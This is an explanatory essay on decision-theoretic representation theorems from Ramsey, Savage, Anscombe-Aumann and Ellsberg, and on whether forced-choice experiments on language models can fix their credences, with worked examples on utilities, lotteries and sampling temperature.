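# Representation theorems in decision theory and whether language models' preferences can fix their credences

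## What a representation theorem says and why it is asked of language models

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and values bear on its choices. One of its main tools is the representation theorem, a proof that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, an observer can describe the agent as weighing how good each outcome is by how likely it is. Philosophers and economists have used such theorems since the 1920s to infer people's degrees of belief from their preferences. The question now arises whether the same can be done for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems readily attach probabilities to claims, but it is not obvious what the probabilities measure.

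Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient has kidney disease, and the model answers "70%". Is that how strongly the model believes it, and if not, is there another number that is? Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that the answer may be just text, unconnected to anything else the model outputs or decides. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give the hypothetical example of a model that says an event is 60% likely but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The bet wins two units for every unit staked, so anyone who cares only about the winnings should take it if they think the event is more than one-third likely. The model's real degree of belief may not have been 60%, it may have wanted something other than the winnings, or it may have had no stable belief at all.

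The difference has practical consequences. Yamin and colleagues observe that a medical model that fails to ask patients follow-up questions could be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it could be treating questions as a burden on the patient. A developer would need a different remedy for each cause. Evaluators have a similar problem with deception, since a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false.

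*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two standard ways to use money to measure a person's credences. An experimenter can offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and see which the subject takes. Or the experimenter can pay for forecasts under a scoring rule. A subject who announces the probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. Someone who is 70% confident can then expect 79 cents from announcing 0.7 but only 75 cents from announcing 0.9, so the subject has a reason to answer honestly. A language model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

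Both methods require the experimenter to know already what the subject wants. Representation theorems may remove that requirement, which is much of their appeal here. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 worked out how to infer a person's degrees of belief from hypothetical choices without knowing their values beforehand.

### Credence, utility and preference

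A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually measured from 0 to 1. Researchers often attribute credences to language models. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) warns that these attributions may be generally false even if models have credences, because the techniques used to attribute them may not track the truth.

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the option will lead to that outcome. A preference ordering ranks options as better than, worse than or exactly as good as one another.

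A simple case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) concerns a walker who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the walker's utilities are these:

| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 1 (very comfortable stroll) | 0 (miserable wet stroll) |
| Take the umbrella | 0.6 (comfortable stroll) | 0.6 (comfortable stroll) |

If the walker's credence in a dry day is 0.7, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Taking it has an expected utility of 0.6, so a walker who maximizes expected utility leaves it.

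An onlooker who sees the walker pick up the umbrella has to reason in the other direction, from the choice to the credence and utilities. The utilities may be as in the table, and the walker's credence in a dry day only 0.5. Or the credence may still be 0.7, and the walker may mind carrying an umbrella so little that a comfortable stroll is worth 0.8. Both explanations fit the choice, just as two explanations fit the medical model's silence.

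The onlooker can learn more by offering the walker a prize and asking whether they would rather win it if the day is dry or if it rains. If the walker chooses the dry day, and the prize is worth the same to them in any weather, then they think a dry day is more likely. The onlooker doesn't need to know how much the walker values the prize, but the inference can fail if that value depends on the weather.

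### Existence, uniqueness and two kinds of axiom

The simplest representation theorem doesn't involve beliefs. Suppose an agent's preferences over a finite list of options are complete (the agent can compare any two) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). Then we can give each option a number so that better options get higher numbers. This is the existence part of the theorem. The uniqueness part concerns how much freedom we have in choosing the numbers. In this case, any numbers that keep the options in the same order will work.

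If the numbers only have to preserve the order of the options, their averages can't reliably rank gambles. An even gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 average of an even gamble between options numbered 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first.

Preferences over gambles fix this. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok must be 4. The two scales differ only in their zero and their unit, like Celsius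 and Fahrenheit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences satisfying their axioms yield a utility scale of this kind.

But their lotteries come with the chances already stated. Ramsey and Leonard Savage set out to derive the probabilities as well, from choices between gambles. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker set out to do so from preferences between propositions. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) gives the general form of such a result. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, then there is a unique probability function and a unique utility function (apart from its zero and unit) such that the agent's preferences match the ranking by expected utility.

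The uniqueness part of a representation theorem matters most to anyone who wants to measure credences. If a credence of 0.7 fits an agent's preferences on one assignment of utilities and a credence of 0.5 fits them on another, the preferences do not determine which credence the agent has. Savage's theorem gives a single probability function, whereas Bolker's can allow several that fit the same preferences, and two of these can even differ on which of two propositions is more probable.

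The axioms come in two kinds. Coherence axioms are those their defenders present as demands of rationality. Transitivity is one, and the usual argument for it is that violating it can cost you money. If you would swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, you end up with A again and less money. Savage's sure-thing principle is another coherence axiom. It requires that if two options give the same outcome in some event, that event should not affect which option you prefer.

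A richness axiom requires enough options, or fine enough distinctions, for the derivation to work. One of Savage's axioms implies that there are events of arbitrarily small probability, like those produced by splitting an event according to the results of a long run of coin tosses. His theorem also requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to circumstances, including absurd ones, such as an option that guarantees a miserable wet stroll even if it does not rain. It would be odd to call someone irrational for having no view about such an option.

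A rough way to tell coherence axioms from richness axioms is to ask whether an agent who maximizes expected utility could violate them. Such an agent automatically obeys the coherence axioms, but it can violate a richness axiom just because it has too few options. Completeness is harder to classify. An agent with a precise credence and utility for everything can compare any two options, but many philosophers deny that rationality requires an opinion about every pair. Most decision theorists, following Jeffrey, require only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without becoming incoherent.

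Richness also affects what an experiment can establish. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using representation theorems to evaluate language models, but notes that the classical theorems cover every conceivable comparison and that some of their axioms have no content for a finite list of options. Andrews therefore uses a different family of results, which test whether a finite set of choices is consistent with maximizing something. These tests suit experiments and keep the existence part of a representation theorem, but they lose uniqueness. In the basic case of purchases at varying prices, many utility functions can fit the same data.

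### How a language model makes a choice

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for applying them to text. The model breaks the user's prompt into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a good model given the words "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". The software then samples a token (draws one at random according to these probabilities), adds it to the text and repeats the process. A next-token probability is the chance that the model will produce a particular token, not a credence, so a high probability for the word "perhaps" need not indicate confidence in any claim.

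Training sets the model's weights in two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Later training turns the model into an assistant. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Neither phase directly trains the model to report its own credences accurately. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the model could still have credences, since tracking what is true may help it predict text.

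Researchers mostly study models' preferences through forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two outcomes, A and B, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only one letter. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set out how the letter comes about. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. If a and b are the scores for the two letters, and all other tokens score too low to matter, then

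P(A) = exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + exp(b/τ)).

The parameter τ, called temperature, controls how random the sampling is. With scores of 2 and 1, the model picks A about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% at 0.5 and about 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks A almost every time. The model favors A at every temperature, but how often it picks A depends partly on a setting the experimenter controls. When a model's weights are public, researchers can read the scores directly. For most commercial models, they have to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. This is easier than with people because each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of the last.

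The order of the options can also affect the choice, so experimenters run each comparison in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues typically took ten samples of each prompt at a temperature of 1, swapped the options, and pooled the counts into a choice frequency. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, likewise pooled ten trials in each order. A frequency well above one half counts as a preference, and one near one half counts as indifference or near-indifference.

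However, pooling the answers from both orders can hide the reason for them. When Mazeika and colleagues offered OpenAI's GPT-4o either 3,000 dollars or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, which gives each option a pooled frequency of exactly one half. A fixed bias toward the letter A would produce the same result. The researchers interpret the pattern as indifference, and their best evidence is that in both orders the model took the money when they raised the sum to 10,000 dollars and the car when they cut it to 1,000.

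The last step is to fit utilities to the frequencies. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility and a spread around it, chosen so that the gaps between outcomes predict how often the model picks one over the other. If the fit is good, the choices behave roughly like a noisy ordering. Utilities for plain outcomes do not reveal credences, because that requires options that include gambles on events whose probabilities the model has not been told.

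### The sceptical argument

With these pieces in place, one can state a case against attributing credences to language models:

1. A model has determinate credences only if its preferences satisfy the axioms of a representation theorem and thereby fix what those credences are.
2. A model's preferences are not rich enough to satisfy the axioms.
3. A model's preferences are not coherent enough to satisfy the axioms.
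4. Even if its preferences were rich and coherent enough, state-dependent utility would leave its credences undetermined.

Therefore, language models have no determinate credences.

Premise 1 is a strong claim about what credences are. Buchak notes a dispute over whether preferences define an agent's degrees of belief or are a way to discover them. The argument needs something close to the first view. If preferences were only evidence of credences, a model whose preferences broke the axioms might still have definite credences that its choices did not reveal. Meacham and Weisberg are among the philosophers who reject the first view, partly because people break the axioms too.

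Premises 2 and 3 correspond to the two kinds of axiom, and a model could fail either one without failing the other. It might rank a short list of options consistently but have no attitude to most of the strange gambles that Savage's theorem requires. Or it might answer every question put to it but have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Premise 4 relates to the earlier proviso about the prize. An agent's utilities are state-dependent if the same outcome has different utility for the agent in different states of the world. Someone who would rather win a glass of lemonade if tomorrow is hot than if it is cold may think that heat is more likely, or may just enjoy lemonade more in the heat. Standard representation theorems represent agents as if their utilities were never state-dependent. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the theorems therefore cannot correctly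 represent someone who does enjoy lemonade more in the heat.

The argument succeeds if premise 1 and at least one of the other premises are true, because each of the others describes a different way preferences can fail to fix credences. Someone who accepts premise 1 and wants to say that a model really is 70% confident therefore has to rebut the other three. Rejecting premise 1 would be enough to block the argument, but it would leave the doctor's question unanswered, since something other than preferences would then have to make 70% the right number.

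## Ramsey and Savage: credences from choices between gambles

Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" sets out the original method for deriving numerical credences from preferences. The difficulty is that a choice reflects both the agent's beliefs and its desires. Ramsey first finds one proposition whose credence the observer can work out without knowing any utilities. He uses that proposition to measure utilities, and then uses the utilities to measure all the other credences.

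### Ramsey's construction

The starting proposition has to be ethically neutral, meaning that the agent does not care about its truth for its own sake. The term has nothing to do with morality. If two possible worlds differ only in whether the proposition is true, the agent values them equally. For most people, the proposition that a particular coin lands heads is ethically neutral.

Call the proposition N, and take two prizes that the agent does not value equally, say a bicycle and a pencil. The observer offers a choice between these gambles:

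- a bicycle if N is true, a pencil if it is false
- a pencil if N is true, a bicycle if it is false

Someone who wants the bicycle and thinks N is more likely than not will take the gamble that pays the bicycle on N. Someone who thinks N is less likely than not will take the other. If the agent is indifferent, its credence in N is therefore 1/2. Writing P for credence and u for utility, indifference means that

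P(N)u(bicycle) + (1 − P(N))u(pencil) = P(N)u(pencil) + (1 − P(N))u(bicycle),

which simplifies to (2P(N) − 1)(u(bicycle) − u(pencil)) = 0. The prizes have different utilities, so P(N) must be 1/2. The observer has to know that the agent prefers one prize to the other, but not by how much.

That condition matters for language models. If a model answered "A" to every question, and an experimenter pooled its answers across both orders of the options, it would seem indifferent between the gambles. This could be mistaken for a credence of 1/2. But the model would also seem indifferent between the bicycle and the pencil, so the test would not apply.

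The proposition must also be neutral, meaning that its truth does not affect how much the agent values the prizes. Suppose the prizes are a glass of lemonade and nothing, the proposition is that tomorrow will be hot, and the agent enjoys lemonade three times as much in the heat. An agent who is indifferent between getting lemonade only if it is hot and getting it only if it is not must then be 25% confident of heat, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. An observer who assumed the proposition was neutral would wrongly infer a credence of 50%.

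Using N, the observer can compare differences in utility. Suppose the agent is indifferent between "a if N, d if not" and "b if N, c if not". Each outcome has a weight of 1/2, so u(a) + u(d) = u(b) + u(c), and therefore u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d).

Equal steps are enough to build a scale. If we set the bicycle at 100 and the pencil at 0, headphones that tie with an even gamble between the two are at 50. A paperback that ties with an even gamble between the headphones and the pencil is at 25. If the agent ranks a concert ticket between the paperback and the headphones, the ticket is between 25 and 50. For a ticket worth 30, five more halvings, with midpoints at 37.5, 31.25, 28.125, 29.6875 and 30.46875, would narrow that range to less than one unit.

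Credences in other propositions follow. Let p be the proposition that it will rain in Chicago tomorrow, and let a, b and c be the concert ticket, the bicycle and the pencil. If the agent is indifferent between a for certain and "b if p, c if not", then u(a) = P(p)u(b) + (1 − P(p))u(c), and rearranging gives

P(p) = (u(a) − u(c)) / (u(b) − u(c)).

With u(b) = 100, u(c) = 0 and u(a) = 30, the agent's credence in rain is 30/100, or 0.3. Choosing a different zero and unit would not change this credence. If we assign the pencil a utility of 50 and the bicycle 250, the ticket's utility becomes 110, and (110 − 50)/(250 − 50) is still 0.3.

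The formula works only if the agent's credences in p and not-p add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that Ramsey's definition presupposes this. An agent might instead give p a weight of 0.3 and not-p a weight of 0.5. It values a gamble that yields 100 if p and 0 if not-p at 30, and the formula returns 0.3. But if the gamble yields 50 instead of 0 when p is false, the agent values it at 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 55, and the formula returns (55 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.1. Ramsey therefore had to suppose that every suitable set of prizes gives the same answer. An experimenter can check this by repeating the measurement with new prizes.

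The proposition p does not have to be neutral, because b is an outcome in which p is true and c is one in which p is false, so their utilities already include any value the agent places on p being true or false. But Ramsey also had to assume that there are outcomes of every value in which p is true, and outcomes of every value in which it is false. If the agent could compare the gamble only with the paperback and the headphones, an observer could conclude only that the agent's credence in rain was between 0.25 and 0.5.

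Ramsey listed axioms for this procedure but only sketched the theorem. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott calls the theorem somewhat incomplete and proves a new one that doesn't require ethically neutral propositions.

### States, outcomes and acts

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first came out in 1954, went the other way round and derived credences before utilities. In Savage's theory, a state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an event is a set of states. An outcome is anything that may happen to the agent. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten:

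| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet and one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

With two states and six outcomes, there are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to assign an outcome to each state. Only three of these are acts the cook can perform, but Savage's postulates apply to all 36.

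Six of the 36 acts are constant, meaning that they give the same outcome in every state. None of the cook's options is constant, but Savage used constant acts to define preferences between outcomes. Preferring a five-egg omelet to no omelet means preferring the act that gives a five-egg omelet in every state to the act that gives no omelet in every state. Savage could therefore start from preferences between acts alone, though some constant acts may be impossible.

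Whoever applies the theory decides how finely to divide the states. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, there should be four states instead of two. At the extreme, a state would be a whole history of the universe and an act would be a plan for the rest of one's life. Savage called the idea of making such a choice "utterly ridiculous" and recommended working with small worlds suited to the problem, but had no general rule for selecting them. A researcher who describes a gamble to a language model selects a small world in writing the prompt, and the model's answer may still depend on something the researcher left out.

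### The seven postulates

Here f, g and h are acts, x and y are outcomes (or the constant acts that give them), and A and B are events. The formula f ≽ g means that the agent finds f at least as good as g, and f ≻ g means that it prefers f to g. The act fAh gives what f gives if A happens and what h gives if it doesn't, so xAy is a bet that gives x if A happens and y otherwise. Comparing f and g "given A" means comparing them after making them identical outside A. An event is null if the agent's preferences never depend on what acts give in it.

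| | In words | In symbols | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive. | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h | Coherence, though many philosophers reject completeness |
| P2 | If two acts agree outside A, it does not matter what they give there. | fAh ≽ gAh if and only if fAh′ ≽ gAh′ | Coherence |
| P3 | The agent ranks outcomes the same way given any event that is not null. | xAh ≽ yAh if and only if x ≽ y | Coherence, if the outcomes are complete |
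| P4 | Which event the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | If x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then xAy ≽ xBy if and only if x′Ay′ ≽ x′By′ | Coherence, if the outcomes are complete |
| P5 | The agent prefers some outcome to some other. | x ≻ y for some x and y | Richness |
| P6 | There is a division of the states so fine that changing either act in any one part leaves a strict preference in place. | If f ≻ g, then for any x there are parts A₁, …, Aₙ such that xAᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xAᵢg for every i | Richness |
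| P7 | If f is at least as good as everything g might give, it is at least as good as g. | If f ≽ g(s) given A for every s in A, then f ≽ g given A; likewise with ≼ | Coherence |

P2 is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced the idea with the example of a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting to find out. P2 is a precise version of this idea that doesn't refer to knowledge.

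P3 and P4 are demands of rationality only if the outcomes are complete. Savage imagined someone going to a picnic who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. The person prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if they learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. If the outcomes are "owning a bathing suit" and "owning a racket", this sensible person violates P3. Savage replied that the real outcomes are things like having a refreshing swim, or sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while one's friends swim. The person need not change their mind about which of those they prefer.

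Savage mainly meant the postulates as a standard for checking one's own decisions. He wrote that when he noticed a cycle in his preferences, he felt the same discomfort as when he noticed a contradiction in his beliefs. He thought the postulates were "crude and shallow" as predictions of how people behave. But someone who wants to measure credences has to care more about whether those predictions are accurate. An agent that violates P2 may be making a mistake, but we can't work out its credences just by calling the violation a mistake.

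### From bets to a single probability

Savage proposed a way to find out which of two eggs someone thinks is more likely to be good. The person picks an egg and wins a dollar if it is good. The experimenter then replaces both eggs with good ones. Without this replacement, both the person's breakfast and the dollar would depend on whether the eggs were good.

An agent considers A at least as likely as B if the agent finds a bet on A at least as good as a bet on B with the same prizes. In symbols, the condition is xAy ≽ xBy, where x ≻ y. P5 guarantees that two such prizes exist, and P4 guarantees that it does not matter which ones we use.

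Savage distinguished this from asking people how likely they think something is, since their answer might have no connection with anything else they do. He also allowed a compromise, which is to ask what they would choose if offered the bets. A model's stated probability is an answer to the direct question. Most forced-choice experiments use the compromise, since the model picks between described options and receives nothing.

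Before we can attach numbers to the likelihood order, it must share one more property with probability. If D cannot happen together with A or with B, then A must be at least as likely as B exactly when "A or D" is at least as likely as "B or D". P2 guarantees this. The bets on A and B both pay the lesser prize y if D happens. Replacing y with x in that case turns them into bets on "A or D" and "B or D", and by P2 this change cannot affect the preference between them.

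Numerical probabilities come from dividing the states into many equally likely parts. Ten coin tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences of heads and tails. If an agent thinks these sequences are equally likely, each must have a probability of 1/1,024 for that agent. Suppose the agent would rather bet on an event E than on any 337 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 338 of them than on E. Then the agent's probability for E is between 337/1,024 and 338/1,024, or between about 0.329 and 0.330. Each extra toss halves the width of this interval.

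Savage's proof uses n almost equal parts, so he did not have to assume a perfectly fair coin. Parts are almost equal if no r of them together are more likely than any r + 1 of them. Let k be the largest number of these parts that E is at least as likely as. Any probability function that matches the agent's likelihood order must then give E a value between (k − 1)/n and (k + 2)/n, so two such functions can differ on E by at most 3/n. Since n can be as large as we like, they cannot differ at all, which makes the probability function unique.

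P6 supplies the fine divisions. It implies that if you think B is less likely than C, the states can be divided into parts so small that adding any one of them to B still leaves it less likely than C. Savage argues that you could pick a coin and toss it so many times that you would still rather bet on C than on "B, or exactly this sequence of heads and tails", whatever the sequence.

The last step is to find the agent's utilities. Savage proved that the agent must be indifferent between acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. We can therefore treat acts as lotteries and measure utilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. If the agent is indifferent between the concert ticket and a bet that gives the bicycle with probability 0.3 and the pencil otherwise, the ticket has a utility of 30 on the earlier scale.

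When there are finitely many outcomes, the full result is that f ≽ g exactly when

P(f gives x₁)u(x₁) + … + P(f gives xₘ)u(xₘ) ≥ P(g gives x₁)u(x₁) + … + P(g gives xₘ)u(xₘ).

There is only one such P, and u is unique apart from the choice of its zero and unit. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, concludes that anyone who accepts the axioms ought to act as if they had a single well-defined belief. But P is unique only among representations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state.

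### An example with 20 lottery tickets

An experimenter can use the same idea without hundreds of coin tosses. Suppose we tell a model that one of 20 lottery tickets will win, each with the same chance. We then let it choose between a prize if E is true and the same prize if one of a certain set of tickets wins. Let E again be rain in Chicago tomorrow, and suppose the model prefers the bet on E to a bet on 6 tickets, but prefers a bet on 7 tickets to the bet on E.

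Six tickets have a 6/20 chance of including the winner, and seven have a 7/20 chance. If the model's preferences fit the theory, its credence in E is between 0.30 and 0.35. Nothing in these two choices favors 0.31 over 0.34. Finding the two neighboring numbers of tickets takes at most five questions, because each question can roughly halve the possibilities.

Only finer lotteries can narrow the interval. With 100 tickets, the model might prefer a bet on E to 32 tickets, but prefer 33 tickets to the bet, which would put its credence between 0.32 and 0.33. A thousand tickets would give a third decimal place. The experimenter gets an exact number only if the model is indifferent between the bet and some number of tickets.

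Random variation in the model's answers limits how precisely this method can measure its credences. Suppose the model's credence in E is 0.33, the prize has a utility of 1, and the difference between the model's scores for the two options is ten times the difference in their expected utility. At a temperature of 1, the model would choose a bet on E over a lottery with 30 winning tickets out of 100 about 57% of the time. With 327 winning tickets out of 1,000, it would choose the bet on E only about 50.7% of the time, and the experimenter would need more than 15,000 answers to distinguish that from an even split. Reading the scores directly would avoid this problem for models with public weights.

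Two checks help show whether the interval can be trusted. First, the model should be indifferent between individual tickets. If it prefers ticket 7 to ticket 13, the number of tickets doesn't measure probability. Second, its choices about bets against E should fit the interval. A model whose credence in E is between 0.30 and 0.35 should prefer a bet against E to 13 tickets, and 14 tickets to a bet against E.

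### Anscombe and Aumann's shortcut

Telling the agent the chances also makes the theorem much easier to prove. In 1963 the statistician Frank Anscombe and the game theorist Robert Aumann changed Savage's acts so that each state leads to a lottery with known chances instead of a definite outcome. They compared the uncertainty about the state to a horse race, where bettors have to judge the odds themselves, and the known chances to a roulette wheel. In *About Subjective Probability*, Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023) discuss this use of objective probabilities to measure subjective ones.

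The MIT lecture notes *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* show how to measure credences using lotteries. Suppose an agent thinks a bet that pays x if A happens and y otherwise is exactly as good as a certain lottery between x and y. The agent's credence in A is then the chance of x in that lottery, provided that this chance does not depend on which x and y we chose. For example, if a bet on rain is exactly as good to the agent as a 33% chance of the same prize, the agent's credence in rain is 0.33. This method does not require fine divisions of the states.

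The proof depends on mixing acts. To mix f and h in equal parts, we give the agent, in each state, an even chance of what f gives there and what h gives there. The History of Economic Thought Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* lists four axioms that carry over from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Two of them are completeness and transitivity. The Archimedean axiom requires that if f ≻ g ≻ h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse. The independence axiom requires that mixing f and g with the same third act, in the same proportions, leaves the preference between them unchanged:

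f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h, for any α above 0 and up to 1.

Suppose there are just two states, rain and dry weather. The four axioms imply that the value of an act is the sum of two expected utilities, each on its own scale, one for the lottery the act gives in rain and one for the lottery it gives in dry weather. A further axiom requires the agent to rank lotteries the same way in both states, so the two scales can differ only in their zero and unit. If a unit of utility adds 3 to the value of an act when it comes in rain and 7 when it comes in dry weather, we divide each number by the total of 10 and get credences of 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in dry weather. Without the further axiom, the two scales could rank lotteries differently, and there would be no common unit of utility to compare across the states.

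Anscombe and Aumann's theorem works with two states, whereas Savage's needs infinitely many, but it requires the agent to take the chances stated in the gambles at face value. A person who has seen many fair roulette wheels may well do so. A language model that reacts to "a 30% chance" much as it does to "a 60% chance" would be a bad subject for this method, because the experimenter measures its credences against those stated chances.

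### What goes wrong without each postulate

Dropping either part of P1, transitivity or completeness, removes the complete order that credences have to match. Without transitivity, an agent could prefer bet A to bet B, B to C, and C to A. No numbers could match those preferences, because A's number would have to be greater than itself. Without completeness, an agent might prefer a bet on E to 4 tickets in a 20-ticket lottery, and 10 tickets to the bet on E, but not rank the bet against any number of tickets in between. Any credence in E between 0.2 and 0.5 would then fit, and a lottery with more tickets would not narrow the range. Savage suspected that a theory without completeness would prove "a blind alley".

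Without P3, a refusal to bet may have nothing to do with how likely the person thinks an event is. The picnicker prefers the bathing suit overall, so the observer takes it to be the better prize. Suppose the picnicker turns down a bet that pays the bathing suit if the picnic is inland and the racket if it is by the water. To the observer, they would seem to think an inland picnic unlikely, when they refused because the bet gives them the wrong item in both places.

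An agent can satisfy P3 and still violate P4. Suppose someone thinks that hot and cold weather are equally likely, and would rather have a lemonade or a scarf than nothing, whatever the weather. They would rather bet on heat to win the lemonade and on cold to win the scarf. An observer who saw only the lemonade bets would conclude that they think heat is more likely, while one who saw only the scarf bets would conclude the opposite. Without P4, which event counts as more likely, judged by an agent's bets, can depend on the prize.

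If P5 fails, the agent is indifferent between all outcomes and, by P2 and P3, also indifferent between all bets on them. Any probability function then fits its preferences, as long as every outcome has the same utility. The same is true of a model that shows no preference between any of the prizes an experimenter offers.

P6 can fail in two relevant ways. First, the states may be too coarse to fix exact credences. If there are only two states and the walker would rather bet on a dry day than on rain, every credence in a dry day above 0.5 fits. Second, the agent's ordering of events may not match any probability function. Savage described an agent that compares events by their size in one region of the states and looks at a second region only to break ties. This agent ranks the whole second region as more likely than an impossible event but less likely than any part of the first region with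 positive size. The second region's probability would therefore have to be greater than zero but smaller than every positive number. According to a later footnote in Savage's book, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found in 1959 that even with finitely many states, an ordering can have all the qualitative features of probability without matching any probability function.

P7 is needed only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, so an experiment with a finite list of prizes can do without it. Savage's counterexample is an agent that adds a bonus to the value of acts whose outcomes come arbitrarily close to a perfect score without ever reaching it. One such act has an expected utility of 1/2, but the bonus raises the agent's valuation to 1, more than the value of any outcome the act could give. The agent satisfies the other six postulates, but expected utility doesn't predict all of its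 preferences.

### Ellsberg's urn

P2 has been the most controversial of the postulates, mainly because of an example by Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you may choose bet 1 or bet 2, and then bet 3 or bet 4:

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
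|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. Bet 1 has a known 1/3 chance of winning and bet 4 has a known 2/3 chance, whereas the chances for the other two bets depend on the unknown proportion of black to yellow. No probabilities fit both preferences. If you prefer bet 1 to bet 2, red must be more likely than black, but if you prefer bet 4 to bet 3, "black or yellow" must be more likely than "red or yellow", which means black must be more likely than red.

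The preferences violate P2. Bets 1 and 2 pay the same on yellow, and so do bets 3 and 4. On the other colors, bet 3 pays the same as bet 1, and bet 4 pays the same as bet 2. Savage's proof needs P2 for the step that adds the same event to both sides of a comparison. Without P2, that step fails and the likelihood order no longer behaves like probability.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that there is no way to infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, "even approximately or qualitatively". He also insisted that the choices are deliberate and orderly. When Ellsberg tried such examples on Savage, Savage made choices that violated his own postulates, and he stood by those choices. Formenti argues that the preferences are common and, at least when the stakes are high enough, rationally defensible.

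Something similar could happen with the 20 tickets. Suppose a model is indifferent between a bet on rain and 5 tickets, and between a bet against rain and 13 tickets. These choices suggest credences of 0.25 in rain and 0.65 in no rain, which add up to 0.90 rather than 1. The model may be valuing both bets less because it does not know the chances. An experimenter who offered only bets on rain would report 0.25 without noticing the problem.

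Economists have since developed theories that weaken P2, and Formenti reviews several of them. In the maxmin model of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the agent has a set of probability functions and judges each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. Suppose the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set, and the prize has a utility of 1. Bet 1 is then worth 1/3 and bet 2 is worth 0, while bet 3 is worth 1/3 and bet 4 is worth 2/3. The model reproduces the usual preferences, but the agent has no single credence in black.

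The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji can fit the same preferences in another way. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the urn holds no black balls and that it holds 60. The agent values a bet by taking the square root of its chance of winning in each case and averaging the two results, which penalizes bets whose chances are uncertain. The four bets have values of about 0.58, 0.41, 0.79 and 0.82, so the agent again prefers bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. But this agent does have a definite credence in black of 1/3, the average of 0 and 2/3.

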